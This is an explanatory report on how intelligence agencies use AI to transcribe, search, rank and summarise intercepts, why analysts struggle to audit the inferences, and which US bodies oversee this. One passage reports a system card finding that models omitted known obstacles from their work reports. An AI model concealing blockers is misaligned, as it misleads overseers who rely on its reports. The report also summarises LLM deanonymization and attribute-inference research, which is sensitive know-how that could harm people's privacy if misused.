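# AI in surveillance and intelligence analysis: oversight when analysts cannot audit what a system infers

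## What AI does in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into reports that officials and military commanders can act on. Much of the raw material is signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted phone calls, texts and other electronic signals, including radar emissions. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, specialise in it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) mostly runs human sources abroad, but its analysts also read intercepts.

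Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency had been building artificial intelligence (AI) into its systems for decades, according to GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. The older tools each did one narrow job, such as recognising which language a caller was speaking. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text, can do several jobs at once, including translating, summarising and answering questions, and write up the result. The write-up may include an inference, which is a conclusion about a person or event that no single source states, such as that two callers who use different names are the same man.

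### One call, from collection to report

In a 2024 NSA podcast episode, *How We Found Bin Laden*, Natalie Laing, then the agency's director of operations, divided the production of signals intelligence into five stages: targeting, collection, processing, analysis and reporting. A hypothetical phone call can illustrate these stages. A man abroad who buys parts for a foreign missile programme calls a freight agent, and the two speak in Russian for four minutes about a late delivery.

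The buyer is a target, a person whose communications the agency has set out to collect. Laing gave two conditions for targeting a signal. It must be foreign, and someone such as the President or the Director of National Intelligence must have asked for that kind of information. The freight agent is not a target, but the agency also collects his half of the conversation. Agencies call this incidental collection.

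The NSA must first convert the data it collects, which may be encrypted, into something a person can play or read. For most of the agency's history, a language analyst then had to listen to it. The Benton Institute's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* notes that this limited the monitoring of international calls to a tiny percentage of the traffic. Even that was more than analysts could handle. In an internal 2011 memo, made public in 2015, the NSA described analysts' "overstuffed queues" and Spanish-language analysts who had begun searching calls by keyword instead of playing them through.

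Keyword search works on speech only after software has turned the speech into text. A leaked NSA memo from 2006, *Human-Language Technology in Your Future*, describes the separate tools involved. For a phone call in Russian, language identification would label the language, speech-to-text would produce a Russian transcript, and machine translation would turn that into English. The tools run in sequence, so a name that speech-to-text gets wrong will also be wrong in the translation.

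Speaker identification works on the sound of the voice. The Intercept (2018) reported on another 2006 memo, in which NSA analysts had used the technology to match old recordings of Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee convicted of spying for the Soviet Union. They already knew whose voice it was, so this was an easier test than picking an unknown caller out of live traffic. A voice match only links one recording to another. To name the speaker, an analyst or a program needs other information, such as a phone number or a nickname that appears in a different file.

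By this point the agency has translated transcripts and probable speakers for a great many calls, and somebody has to choose which to read. In Laing's example from the hunt for Osama bin Laden, analysts would follow up a signal connected with his courier and drop a neighbouring one from a local taxi driver. The agency has to build thresholds for such choices into the processing. In a further leaked memo, the NSA described software that would estimate the intelligence value of each intercept, partly from analysts' past behaviour, much as Amazon predicts what a shopper will buy. It hoped that an analyst would find the best five intercepts at the top of the queue each morning. According to another memo, the NSA also had machine translation in more than 70 languages and used it to decide whether a text deserved careful translation by a person.

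Ranking is easy to overlook because it produces no statement to dispute. But if the software places the buyer's call two-thousandth in the queue, probably no one will hear it.

The next step is analysis. Laing pointed out that a language analyst cannot ask the two men what they meant, and has to draw on their tone of voice, whether they have spoken before and why they might be talking now. Jon Darby, her predecessor, compared the wider job to a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on the box and some of the pieces at the bottom of the ocean. Analysts had only modest tools for a long time. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief written around 2020 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes them working with several separate queues on their screens and spreadsheets they filled in by hand. The brief predicts that software will take over much of this work. It would summarise incoming reports, pull out the people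 and places in them, and map contacts as a network, with points for people, organisations and events and lines for the connections between them. Analysts could then use the map to infer who the key figures were and what kind of tie joined them. That is a large step for the freight agent, who starts as a voice on one call and becomes a point in a missile network, with a line to the buyer.

The newest use of AI in intelligence analysis is answering questions. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in the agency's files that seem relevant to an analyst's question, and an LLM writes an answer from them. The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal, reports on two prototypes of this sort. One proposes a document's secrecy classification, and the other lets analysts ask questions about large collections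 of documents. The researchers said that many existing designs fall short of what intelligence work requires. They also found that the search method matters a good deal, since summaries based on an older keyword method scored worse than those based on two methods that take account of meaning. However, they tested the methods on public web pages, with questions on topics such as the cost of funerals in Australia, so the results don't show how well the methods would handle garbled transcripts of people who are trying not to be understood.

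Reporting is the last stage. Several people check each NSA report before it goes out, Laing said, and the rules forbid opinion, embellishment and any mention of the sources and methods behind the information. The minister or general who reads about the freight agent therefore cannot see where the information came from, and relies on the people who approved the report.

### If the freight agent is American

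US law treats the call differently if one of the speakers is a US person, meaning a US citizen, a permanent resident or one of certain US organisations. The most relevant statute is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US companies without individual warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits mostly in secret, approves the procedures. Section 702 bars an agency from targeting an American freight agent, but the agency could well end up holding his calls with a foreigner it does target.

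Two sets of rules govern what happens to those calls. Minimisation rules require agencies to delete, mask or restrict information about people who are not targets, so a report might refer to an unnamed US person instead of naming the agent. Other rules cover queries, which are searches of communications already collected, such as a search for the agent's phone number. The controversy over Section 702 is largely about these queries because, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* explains, they let officials retrieve Americans' private messages from a programme aimed at foreigners.

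Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 when Congress did not renew it, but court orders already in force allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton has testified that the lapse caused no substantial drop in the number of foreign communications collected.

### What the agencies had deployed by late 2026

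The CIA has been the most forthcoming. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in an April 2026 speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises coverage by Politico, calls that report fully autonomous. Defense One's account does not go that far, so the safer reading is that an AI system wrote the report and the extent of any human editing is unknown.

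Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" for the platforms analysts use. They are to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and flag trends for people to review. He insisted that they would not do the analysts' thinking. That is hard to reconcile with having them help draft key judgments, which are a report's main conclusions, because drafting a conclusion involves at least some of the thinking. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The CIA's OSIRIS, an LLM tool already in use, summarises public material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

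The NSA has given fewer specifics. Its then director, Paul Nakasone, said in 2023 that the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission", according to Defense One's *NSA 'recently completed' AI strategic study, director says* (2023). Three years later, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, expected AI to greatly speed up tasks that take days or weeks. ExecutiveBiz quotes him as saying that volume had always been a problem and that AI could get analysts "to the nuggets" sooner. Imbordino's job is defending networks, so his plans for triage may not match what the signals intelligence side of the agency is doing.

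The NSA is also reorganising, while a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs all the intelligence agencies to buy and field AI faster. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), which relies on anonymous sources, reports that five mission centres, one of them for AI, will replace the existing directorates and should be fully working by January 2027. The agency did not comment. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of the Washington Post's original story, leaves open whether the centres will replace the old divisions or sit on top of them. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), which relays the same reporting, mentions a new desktop AI tool for staff called "Ask Mary" and the agency's use of Mythos,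 an advanced model from Anthropic, despite a Pentagon ban on the company.

These statements are all far less detailed than the documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which include the memos on speech and translation. Those documents show that the NSA was transcribing, translating and ranking calls well over a decade ago, but they predate LLMs. The agencies did not confirm the documents. When a reporter asked about speech-to-text in 2015, the intelligence community's chief lawyer, Robert Litt, would not acknowledge that the technique existed, according to The Intercept (2015). GCHQ complained in a 2009 internal assessment that the results of American accuracy tests were not public, and outsiders have even less information about how often the transcripts were wrong.

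The public record for the UK is thinner and more speculative. In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, said jointly that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Most of the rest is inferred from leaks, contracts and policy papers. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by the campaign group Privacy International, hedges its conclusions accordingly, saying that agencies "appear" to use AI in many ways and that the tools can "likely" map relationships and identify targets. It cites a contract for Amazon to host British intelligence data, which the Financial Times reported in 2021, and an extra £330 million over four years for a government fund that invests in security technology. Such contracts show that the agencies can store and process data on a large scale, but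 not what analysts do with it. The evidence is firmer for one older tool. According to Biometric Update, the NSA shared with GCHQ a system called Voice RT, which combined translation, speaker identification, transcription and search.

### The person who signs

American officials say that a human remains in charge. Kosiba said a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, ExecutiveGov reported. But he was talking about compliance with the law, and an agency can lawfully obtain and search a call and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Ellis has said that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite conclusions that AI helped to produce, according to The Cipher Brief.

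Suppose an LLM tool gives an analyst a paragraph saying that the freight agent is a knowing member of the missile network. She replays the four-minute call and hears two men discussing a late delivery. The tool's conclusion may rest on a voice match with another recording, a nickname that the translation software rendered in two different ways, or the pattern of forty calls that nobody has listened to. Auditing the conclusion means reproducing it, tracing it to its sources and judging whether they justify it. To do that, she would need to know which evidence the system used and how much weight it gave each piece. The tool may give her only a list of documents. Her name goes on the report, but she may be unable to tell a colleague why the system put the freight agent in the network.

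## Why a system's inferences are hard to trace

An analyst can succeed at one part of an audit and fail at another. A system that confuses the freight agent's voice with another man's will probably do so on every run, so she can reproduce its conclusion even though it is wrong. She may have the conclusion's full provenance, the record of which sources and processing steps produced each claim, but find that it leads to forty calls about late deliveries, none of which shows what the agent knew. She may also find good evidence for a conclusion that nobody can reproduce, such as a call in which the agent talks openly about missiles. Which check fails depends a good deal on the kind of output the system has produced.

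### Scores

A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into categories. Suppose one scores the freight agent 0.87 out of 1 for membership of the missile network. It calculates this score from features, measurable facts such as how often he calls the buyer and how many of his other contacts are already in the network. The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, so an analyst can see which feature contributed most. More powerful classifiers let features interact. Late-night calls might raise the score only for people who also change phones often, and there may be thousands of such combinations. The analyst sees the same 0.87 either way, but there may be no short explanation of how the more powerful classifier produced it.

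*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note on AI and Section 702, describes a common trade-off in which a model's decisions become harder to explain as its predictions improve. According to the note, the popular label "black box" is exaggerated, but people often cannot explain an individual decision by such a model.

Even if analysts could read the weights, they could not tell from them whether the score is justified. A large weight on calls to known members means that people who made such calls in the past examples were often members themselves. But a freight agent might make the same calls because his job is to call people who ship things.

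A score of 0.87 also doesn't necessarily mean an 87% chance of being right. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match pseudonymous online accounts that belonged to the same person, and found that a high similarity score did not reliably mean a correct match. Some scores are more informative. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o guess people's party from their posts and rate its own confidence from 1 to 5. The least confident guesses were about as accurate as coin flips, and the most confident were much more accurate. The researchers could check this only because they already had good evidence of each person's party. An agency seldom learns for certain who belonged to a missile network, so it will struggle to establish how often inferences scored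 0.87 are correct.

### Search

A system has to find a message before it can draw a conclusion from it. The older method is a keyword index, which lists each term with every document that contains it. An analyst who searches for "centrifuge" gets the messages containing that word and can see why each one came up, but the search misses messages in which a buyer calls centrifuges "washing machines" instead.

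The newer way uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that stands for the meaning of a text. A model computes one for every message in advance and another for the analyst's question. The search program then returns the messages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

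In this formula, q is the question's embedding and d is the message's. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only direction counts. With two numbers per text, a question at (3, 4) and a message about machine parts at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A message about a wedding, at (−4, 3), scores 0. Real embeddings have no number labelled "missiles" or "weddings", so an analyst who sees a score of 0.96 can tell that the model puts the two texts close together, but not why.

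According to the Texas note, the tools that the NSA and CIA now use on Section 702 data probably resemble a search engine that combines both kinds of index. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues by analogy with public search engines because the agencies redact most of what they write about their databases and query software.

Suppose the collection holds 10 million messages and the tool shows the analyst the 200 best matches. She sees 0.002% of it. If 1,000 messages bear on her question, she has at most a fifth of them, but she cannot work that out because she does not know that there are 1,000. A search's recall is the share of relevant documents it finds. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) points out that recall usually cannot be computed for a large and changing collection, because the total number of relevant documents is unknown. Spot checks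 would not help much. Even if the tool missed 800 relevant messages, more than nine in ten random samples of 1,000 from the rest of the collection would contain none of them.

Results vary widely across tests on collections where researchers know the answer. In *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a good embedding model found about 95% of the relevant documents in two legal test sets when it could return 300 results per question. That is reassuring, but a second program that re-ranks the results cannot recover anything the first search missed.

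*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) tested leading embedding models on a task that looks trivial. The test had 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two right answers. The models struggled to get even 20% of the answers into their top 100 results, while an ordinary keyword search was nearly perfect. In a version with only 46 descriptions, replacing the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut the keyword search's score by more than 89% and one embedding model's score by 39%. People hiding something choose their synonyms on purpose, so an agency has reason to run both kinds of search.

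The researchers built their test to expose a mathematical limit. An embedding with d numbers has only so much room. If a search over n documents is to be able to return every possible set of k documents, with a clear gap in similarity between those k and the rest, then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents and 2γ is the size of the gap. The proof is short. Each set needs its own query, the gap forces those queries to lie some distance apart, and only a limited number of points fit into a space of d dimensions at that distance. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly normal, returning any 200 of 10 million messages takes at least 985 numbers per embedding. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The real requirement is probably well above the minimum.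 For pairs drawn from 100 documents the formula gives 4, but even vectors that the researchers tuned directly to the test needed more than 18.

The theorem is a limited guide to practice because it covers every conceivable set of messages, most of which no analyst will ever want, and it does not identify the sets that a given system will miss. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) adds that some documents can never be the closest match to any query. This applies only to programs that compare vectors without dividing by their lengths, since under cosine similarity a query identical to a document always gets the maximum score.

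One remedy is to have an LLM read the documents directly. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions at once, it answered every question correctly. Nobody can give a model 10 million messages at once, and performance drops well before that point. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports follow-up tests on the same task. The best method of this kind put 34% of the right answers in its top two results with 46 documents and 13% with 5,000. A standard embedding search fell from 16% to 2.5%.

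Intercepts may be harder to search than most text because so many are alike. *RARE* (2026) compared search across four subject areas and found that it got worse where documents closely resembled one another, but improved where several documents contained the same fact. The freight agent's calls about late deliveries will resemble thousands of other agents' calls, and he may mention a missile part in only one call.

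An overlooked setting can also hide evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes an LLM system for investigating computer break-ins whose search returned only the ten most frequent items of each type. In one case, the attackers controlled their software from more than ten internet addresses, and the limit "silently dropped" the eleventh. In another, the system found 27% of the evidence when it could pass 20,000 characters to the LLM, and 98% when it could pass 60,000. The researchers noticed the missing evidence because they had a list of the right answers.

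*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) predicts that such retrieval misses will outlast the better-known problem of LLMs making things up, because LLMs are improving quickly while the search methods that feed them are improving slowly. The paper is about medical tools, but its reasoning is general.

### Summaries

After the search selects passages, an LLM summarizes them and may include a claim that none of them supports. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), of the US Air Force's Institute of Technology, warned in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* that such inventions could be catastrophic in wartime if senior commanders relied on the summaries. They were writing about much weaker models than today's. An analyst who has time can catch an unsupported claim by looking for it in the sources.

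Omissions are harder to catch because a missing fact has no citation to follow. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), lists this problem under "Blocker Deception". A passage from the card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the obstacles as "known", meaning that the models had run into them and left them out of their reports. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduced these omissions.

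The same failure could occur in the freight agent's case. The analyst asks the LLM to summarise the agent's forty calls, but three of the recordings will not open, and the LLM summarises the other thirty-seven without mentioning it. She checks every sentence and finds a source for each. In one of the missing calls, the agent may ask the buyer what the parts are for, which would suggest that he did not know. To discover the gap from the calls themselves, she would have to go through all forty, which the summary was meant to spare her.

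The model's written reasoning might reveal the problem sooner. Current LLMs write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* acknowledges that these can contain information "the final answer leaves out". OpenAI withholds the full reasoning because rivals could use it to train their own models without the same safeguards. Users normally get a summary and can see how the model used its tools, so an analyst who checks these may find a failed attempt to open a recording.

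### Conclusions from harmless fragments

Everything so far assumes that a document somewhere contains the fact in question. But an LLM can also infer a fact from unrelated remarks.

Lee and colleagues tested this with political views. They used the posts of 3,511 members of a debating site who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and of about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in one of the two parties' forums. GPT-4o guessed each person's party from posts in categories other than politics. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false ones. Random guessing would score 0.5. On Reddit, the model scored 0.61 when it judged a person's comments in one forum at a time, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each person. The combined score on the debating site was 0.69. Posts about religion revealed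 people's party more than posts about sport or music did, and words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" also helped. Choosing between two parties is fairly easy, and the Reddit users were committed partisans, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would probably do better.

Lermen and colleagues went further and inferred names. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They then had an LLM agent with web access try to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for most of the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The researchers also ran the agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, and judged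 that it had identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried. They could not be sure of that figure because, like an intelligence analyst in most cases, they had no list of the real names and had to check each match by hand.

Location works in a similar way. A person who mentions a distinctive landmark reveals the city without naming it, and *Beyond PII* (2025) found that software for removing names and places from text does little to prevent this. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the general procedure, which is to insert someone's writing into a prompt that asks for attributes such as age, location or gender, then count how many answers match the truth. Military secrecy rules already account for such inferences. Caballero and Jenkins mention "classification by combination", under which certain unclassified facts become classified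 once somebody puts them together.

These inferences are hard to audit because an analyst can trace one to all its sources and still not know whether it is justified. Suppose the tool concludes from the forty calls that the freight agent sympathises with the government that is building the missile. The analyst can open every call it used. In one he grumbles about a newspaper, in another he mentions a religious holiday, and in a third he praises a singer, but he never states his view of the government. The model connected these remarks through associations it learned from its training text, and she cannot look those up. She can ask the model to explain its conclusion, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced it.

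She can check some inferences against other records. If the tool has worked out where the agent lives, phone records may confirm it, and then it hardly matters how the tool got there. Sympathies and guilty states of mind leave no such record, so she cannot check the claim that the agent is a knowing member of the network this way. That claim could also do him the most harm.

### Errors in a chain

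A conclusion about the freight agent may depend on speech-to-text, translation, speaker identification, search and summary. If each stage is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of conclusions would involve an error in at least one stage, even though each tool's maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. With ten such stages, the chance that all are right drops to about 60%.

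The errors are unlikely to be independent. A bad phone line may spoil both the transcript and the voice match, which concentrates the errors in fewer calls and leaves more calls without any. However the errors are related, five stages that are each right 95% of the time will all be right between 75% and 95% of the time. But the 95% may come from tests on clean material. A translation program that correctly translates 95% of error-free Russian will do worse on a garbled transcript, and the share of calls that every stage gets right can then fall below 75%.

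A later stage can sometimes correct an earlier stage's error. Lermen and colleagues built a second system that shows when this works. An LLM extracted identifying details from each person's posts, an embedding search drew up a shortlist of candidates, and a stronger LLM picked one. The researchers used it to match people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were correct, the embedding search alone found 4.4% of the people. Adding the stronger LLM raised this to 45.1%, largely because it could tell good candidates from bad ones. However, it could not identify anyone the search had left off the shortlist. In a separate test on Reddit, the 15-person shortlist included the right person only about 80% of the time, which limited the whole system to about 80%.

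An analyst would need the output of every stage of the system, and the skill to judge each one, to find where an error occurred. She may know Russian well enough to correct the transcript but be unable to tell whether a voice match is reliable.

### Asking again

An analyst who repeats a question to check an LLM's answer may get a different one, because LLMs usually choose their words with an element of chance. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got each of the others wrong at least once. The figure does not separate questions it always got wrong from those it sometimes got right, and an analyst who asked only once could not tell which kind hers was.

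Suppliers also replace their models. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) says the company will regularly update the model behind a single product name, so the same name could refer to different software a month later. OpenAI has withdrawn other models, and its safety document for o3 and o4-mini now carries a notice that the system is no longer in production. Even an ordinary upgrade can change what an analyst reads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the new model writes more briefly by default, and that OpenAI advised developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". An agency that kept the old instruction might get summaries that leave more out. OpenAI's service also discards the model's earlier reasoning if the user edits the conversation or goes back to an older version, which makes it difficult to replay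 a session exactly.

An agency could avoid some of this difficulty by running a frozen copy of each model on its own computers and logging every search, though how far agencies do this is unclear. An analyst could then repeat a result, but she might still lack access to the training data, which the supplier may treat as a trade secret, or to the details of how the agency intercepted a phone call, which may be classified above her clearance. An outside researcher would not have the training data, the interception details or the model's answer.

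The collection also changes, so an analyst who repeats the search a year later will be searching a different set of messages. New intercepts arrive every day and push old ones out of the top 200. If the freight agent turns out to be American, minimisation rules may require the agency to delete calls that the system used.

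## Who oversees intelligence agencies' use of AI

If the analyst cannot audit the tool's claim that the freight agent is a knowing member of the missile network but signs the report anyway, an overseer might still catch the problem. Overseers are the courts, inspectors, boards and committees outside an agency's chain of command that check its work. Lawmakers set many of them up after revelations about whom the agencies had been spying on, so their powers mainly concern how an agency collects, keeps and searches communications. Agencies have mostly judged for themselves whether the conclusions they draw from those communications are sound.

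### The surveillance court

Under the original 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an official who wants to tap someone's phone must persuade a FISC judge that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, by contrast, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the court with the rules for targeting, minimisation and queries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court can approve the certification for up to a year or order the government to fix its shortcomings. It also reviews each agency's compliance record. The judges therefore see the rules under which an analyst may search for the freight agent's calls, and they hear about violations, but they do not routinely see what a tool inferred from the calls.

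The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used to hear almost entirely from the government. Since 2024, an amicus curiae, an outside adviser who can argue the other side, must take part in every annual Section 702 review, according to the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). An amicus can change the outcome. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes one who alerted the court that vetting foreign travellers could reveal the identities of Americans they had been in contact with. The NSA now generally passes on an American's details in such cases only if they are necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and probably contain significant foreign intelligence. The post suggests these limits may be excessive. An amicus could press the court about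 AI inferences in the same way, though the public would probably not find out for months.

Defenders of the existing rules draw on the court's reasoning about automated processing, but little is known about its present view of AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court's latest opinion, from March 2026, faulted search filters that the FBI used, and that the government had still not released the opinion by late October, six weeks after a legal deadline.

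A judge might see the inference if the government asked to target the American freight agent. Section 702 forbids targeting him, so the government would need an individual order, and its application would have to include a sworn statement of the facts that make him look like a foreign agent. A score of 0.87 alone would be weak support for that statement. But the judge would normally hear only the government's side, and would depend on the official to disclose that the score came from a classifier. If Congress does not renew Section 702, the government will generally also need such an order for each foreign target once the current authorisation expires in March 2027. Judges would then see more of the reasoning behind targeting, but still not the conclusions that analysts draw afterwards.

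### Congress and the inspectors general

Federal law requires the agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about classified activities. The committees can summon officials, issue subpoenas and write the bills that authorise the agencies' spending, but they cannot order the CIA to withdraw a report or switch off a tool unless Congress passes a law.

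Congress passed one such law on AI in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how its AI performs, including its "transparency", "lawfulness" and "trustworthiness". The section also calls for template contract terms that cover rights to technical data and reduce the agencies' dependence on proprietary information. Those terms could help an analyst whose supplier treats the training data as a trade secret. But agencies only have to consider them, and the section does not define transparency or require the agencies to send their evaluations to Congress.

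The House committee's intelligence bill for 2027 would spend much more on access to the most advanced models and create a chief AI officer to coordinate strategy across the agencies, ExecutiveGov reported. It would also bar agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. The proposed ban suggests the House committee does not entirely trust the agencies to keep it informed.

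Members who learn something may be unable to disclose it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, warned colleagues in April 2026 that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems", but the court's opinion stayed secret even after the committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman asked for its release. Some members may attend the court's hearings, though PCLOB's staff described this access as limited.

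Inspectors general work inside a department or agency, but the law protects their independence. They can examine almost any record and interview staff. They publish findings and recommendations, which the agency may reject. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches for Americans. But he would not say the problems were entirely in the past, and he found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed, according to IBTimes UK.

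In an earlier audit, dated December 2024, the same office examined the FBI's and the Drug Enforcement Administration's efforts to adopt AI. It found, among other obstacles, that suppliers did not always make clear which of their products contained AI. An agency in that position cannot give an inspector a complete list of its AI tools, let alone explain what they infer.

An inspector general could in principle pull the file on the freight agent and ask how the analyst reached her conclusion, and no other American overseer is as well placed to do so. But an office with a few hundred staff cannot check many such files, and inspectors general are easier to remove than they once seemed. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, who oversees the NSA. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The House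 bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general new law enforcement powers to investigate fraud, waste and mismanagement, but not bad analysis.

### A privacy board with one member

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, to look at whole surveillance programmes. Its five seats are split between the parties. Its members and staff can read classified files and interview officials, and they publish what they can. The board can advise agencies but cannot give them orders, so its influence comes from telling the public and Congress things they would not otherwise know.

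The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has lacked a quorum since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its Democratic members. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed, explained to Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the law requires at least three members for the board to do business. The only remaining member is Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that the board cannot open or close projects without a quorum, but staff may continue those it had already approved.

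LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a district judge declared their dismissals null and void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). An appeals court then put the ruling on hold because Congress must explicitly restrict the president's power to remove such officials and had not done so for this board, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. The case was delayed while the Supreme Court dealt with *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026 the former members' lawyer argued before an appeals panel that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the president's executive office, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*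 (2026).

The board's April 2026 report on Section 702 shows the effect of losing its quorum. The full board approved the project in December 2024, but staff wrote the report and no quorum voted on it. Wyden dismissed it as the work of a lone Trump appointee, while a spokesperson replied that the board was still producing professional staff reports under rules it had adopted when it had a quorum (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The report's figures look sound, and the court and the Justice Department's inspector general had reached similar conclusions about the FBI's improvement. But the report lacks the debate among members seen in 2023, when the board split three to two and the majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications. The 2026 report includes a concern that FBI agents may now be running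 too few of these searches.

The staff found that the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024, and that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules in the months after Congress tightened them in 2024. These rates don't measure how often the resulting conclusions were right. Wrong conclusions could reach the president, because 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained information that the NSA had obtained under Section 702.

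In a November 2025 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that tools such as Clearview AI's facial recognition had become important to the FBI's counterterrorism work, and disclosed for the first time that the bureau uses commercially available data (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025, *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*). The board's recent announcements, collected on its *Events and Press* page, include no similar report on the NSA or CIA, and it cannot start a new project on either agency until it has a quorum.

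The board also reviews the system through which Europeans can complain about American surveillance. EPIC, a US privacy group, describes the board's independence as a core part of the legal basis for the agreement that lets companies send personal data from the EU to the US.

### What an analyst must tell the reader

One rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, addresses the quality of conclusions. The Director of National Intelligence issued its current form in 2015, and it sets standards for finished analysis across the American agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and explain how uncertain their main judgments are and why. They must also keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgments.

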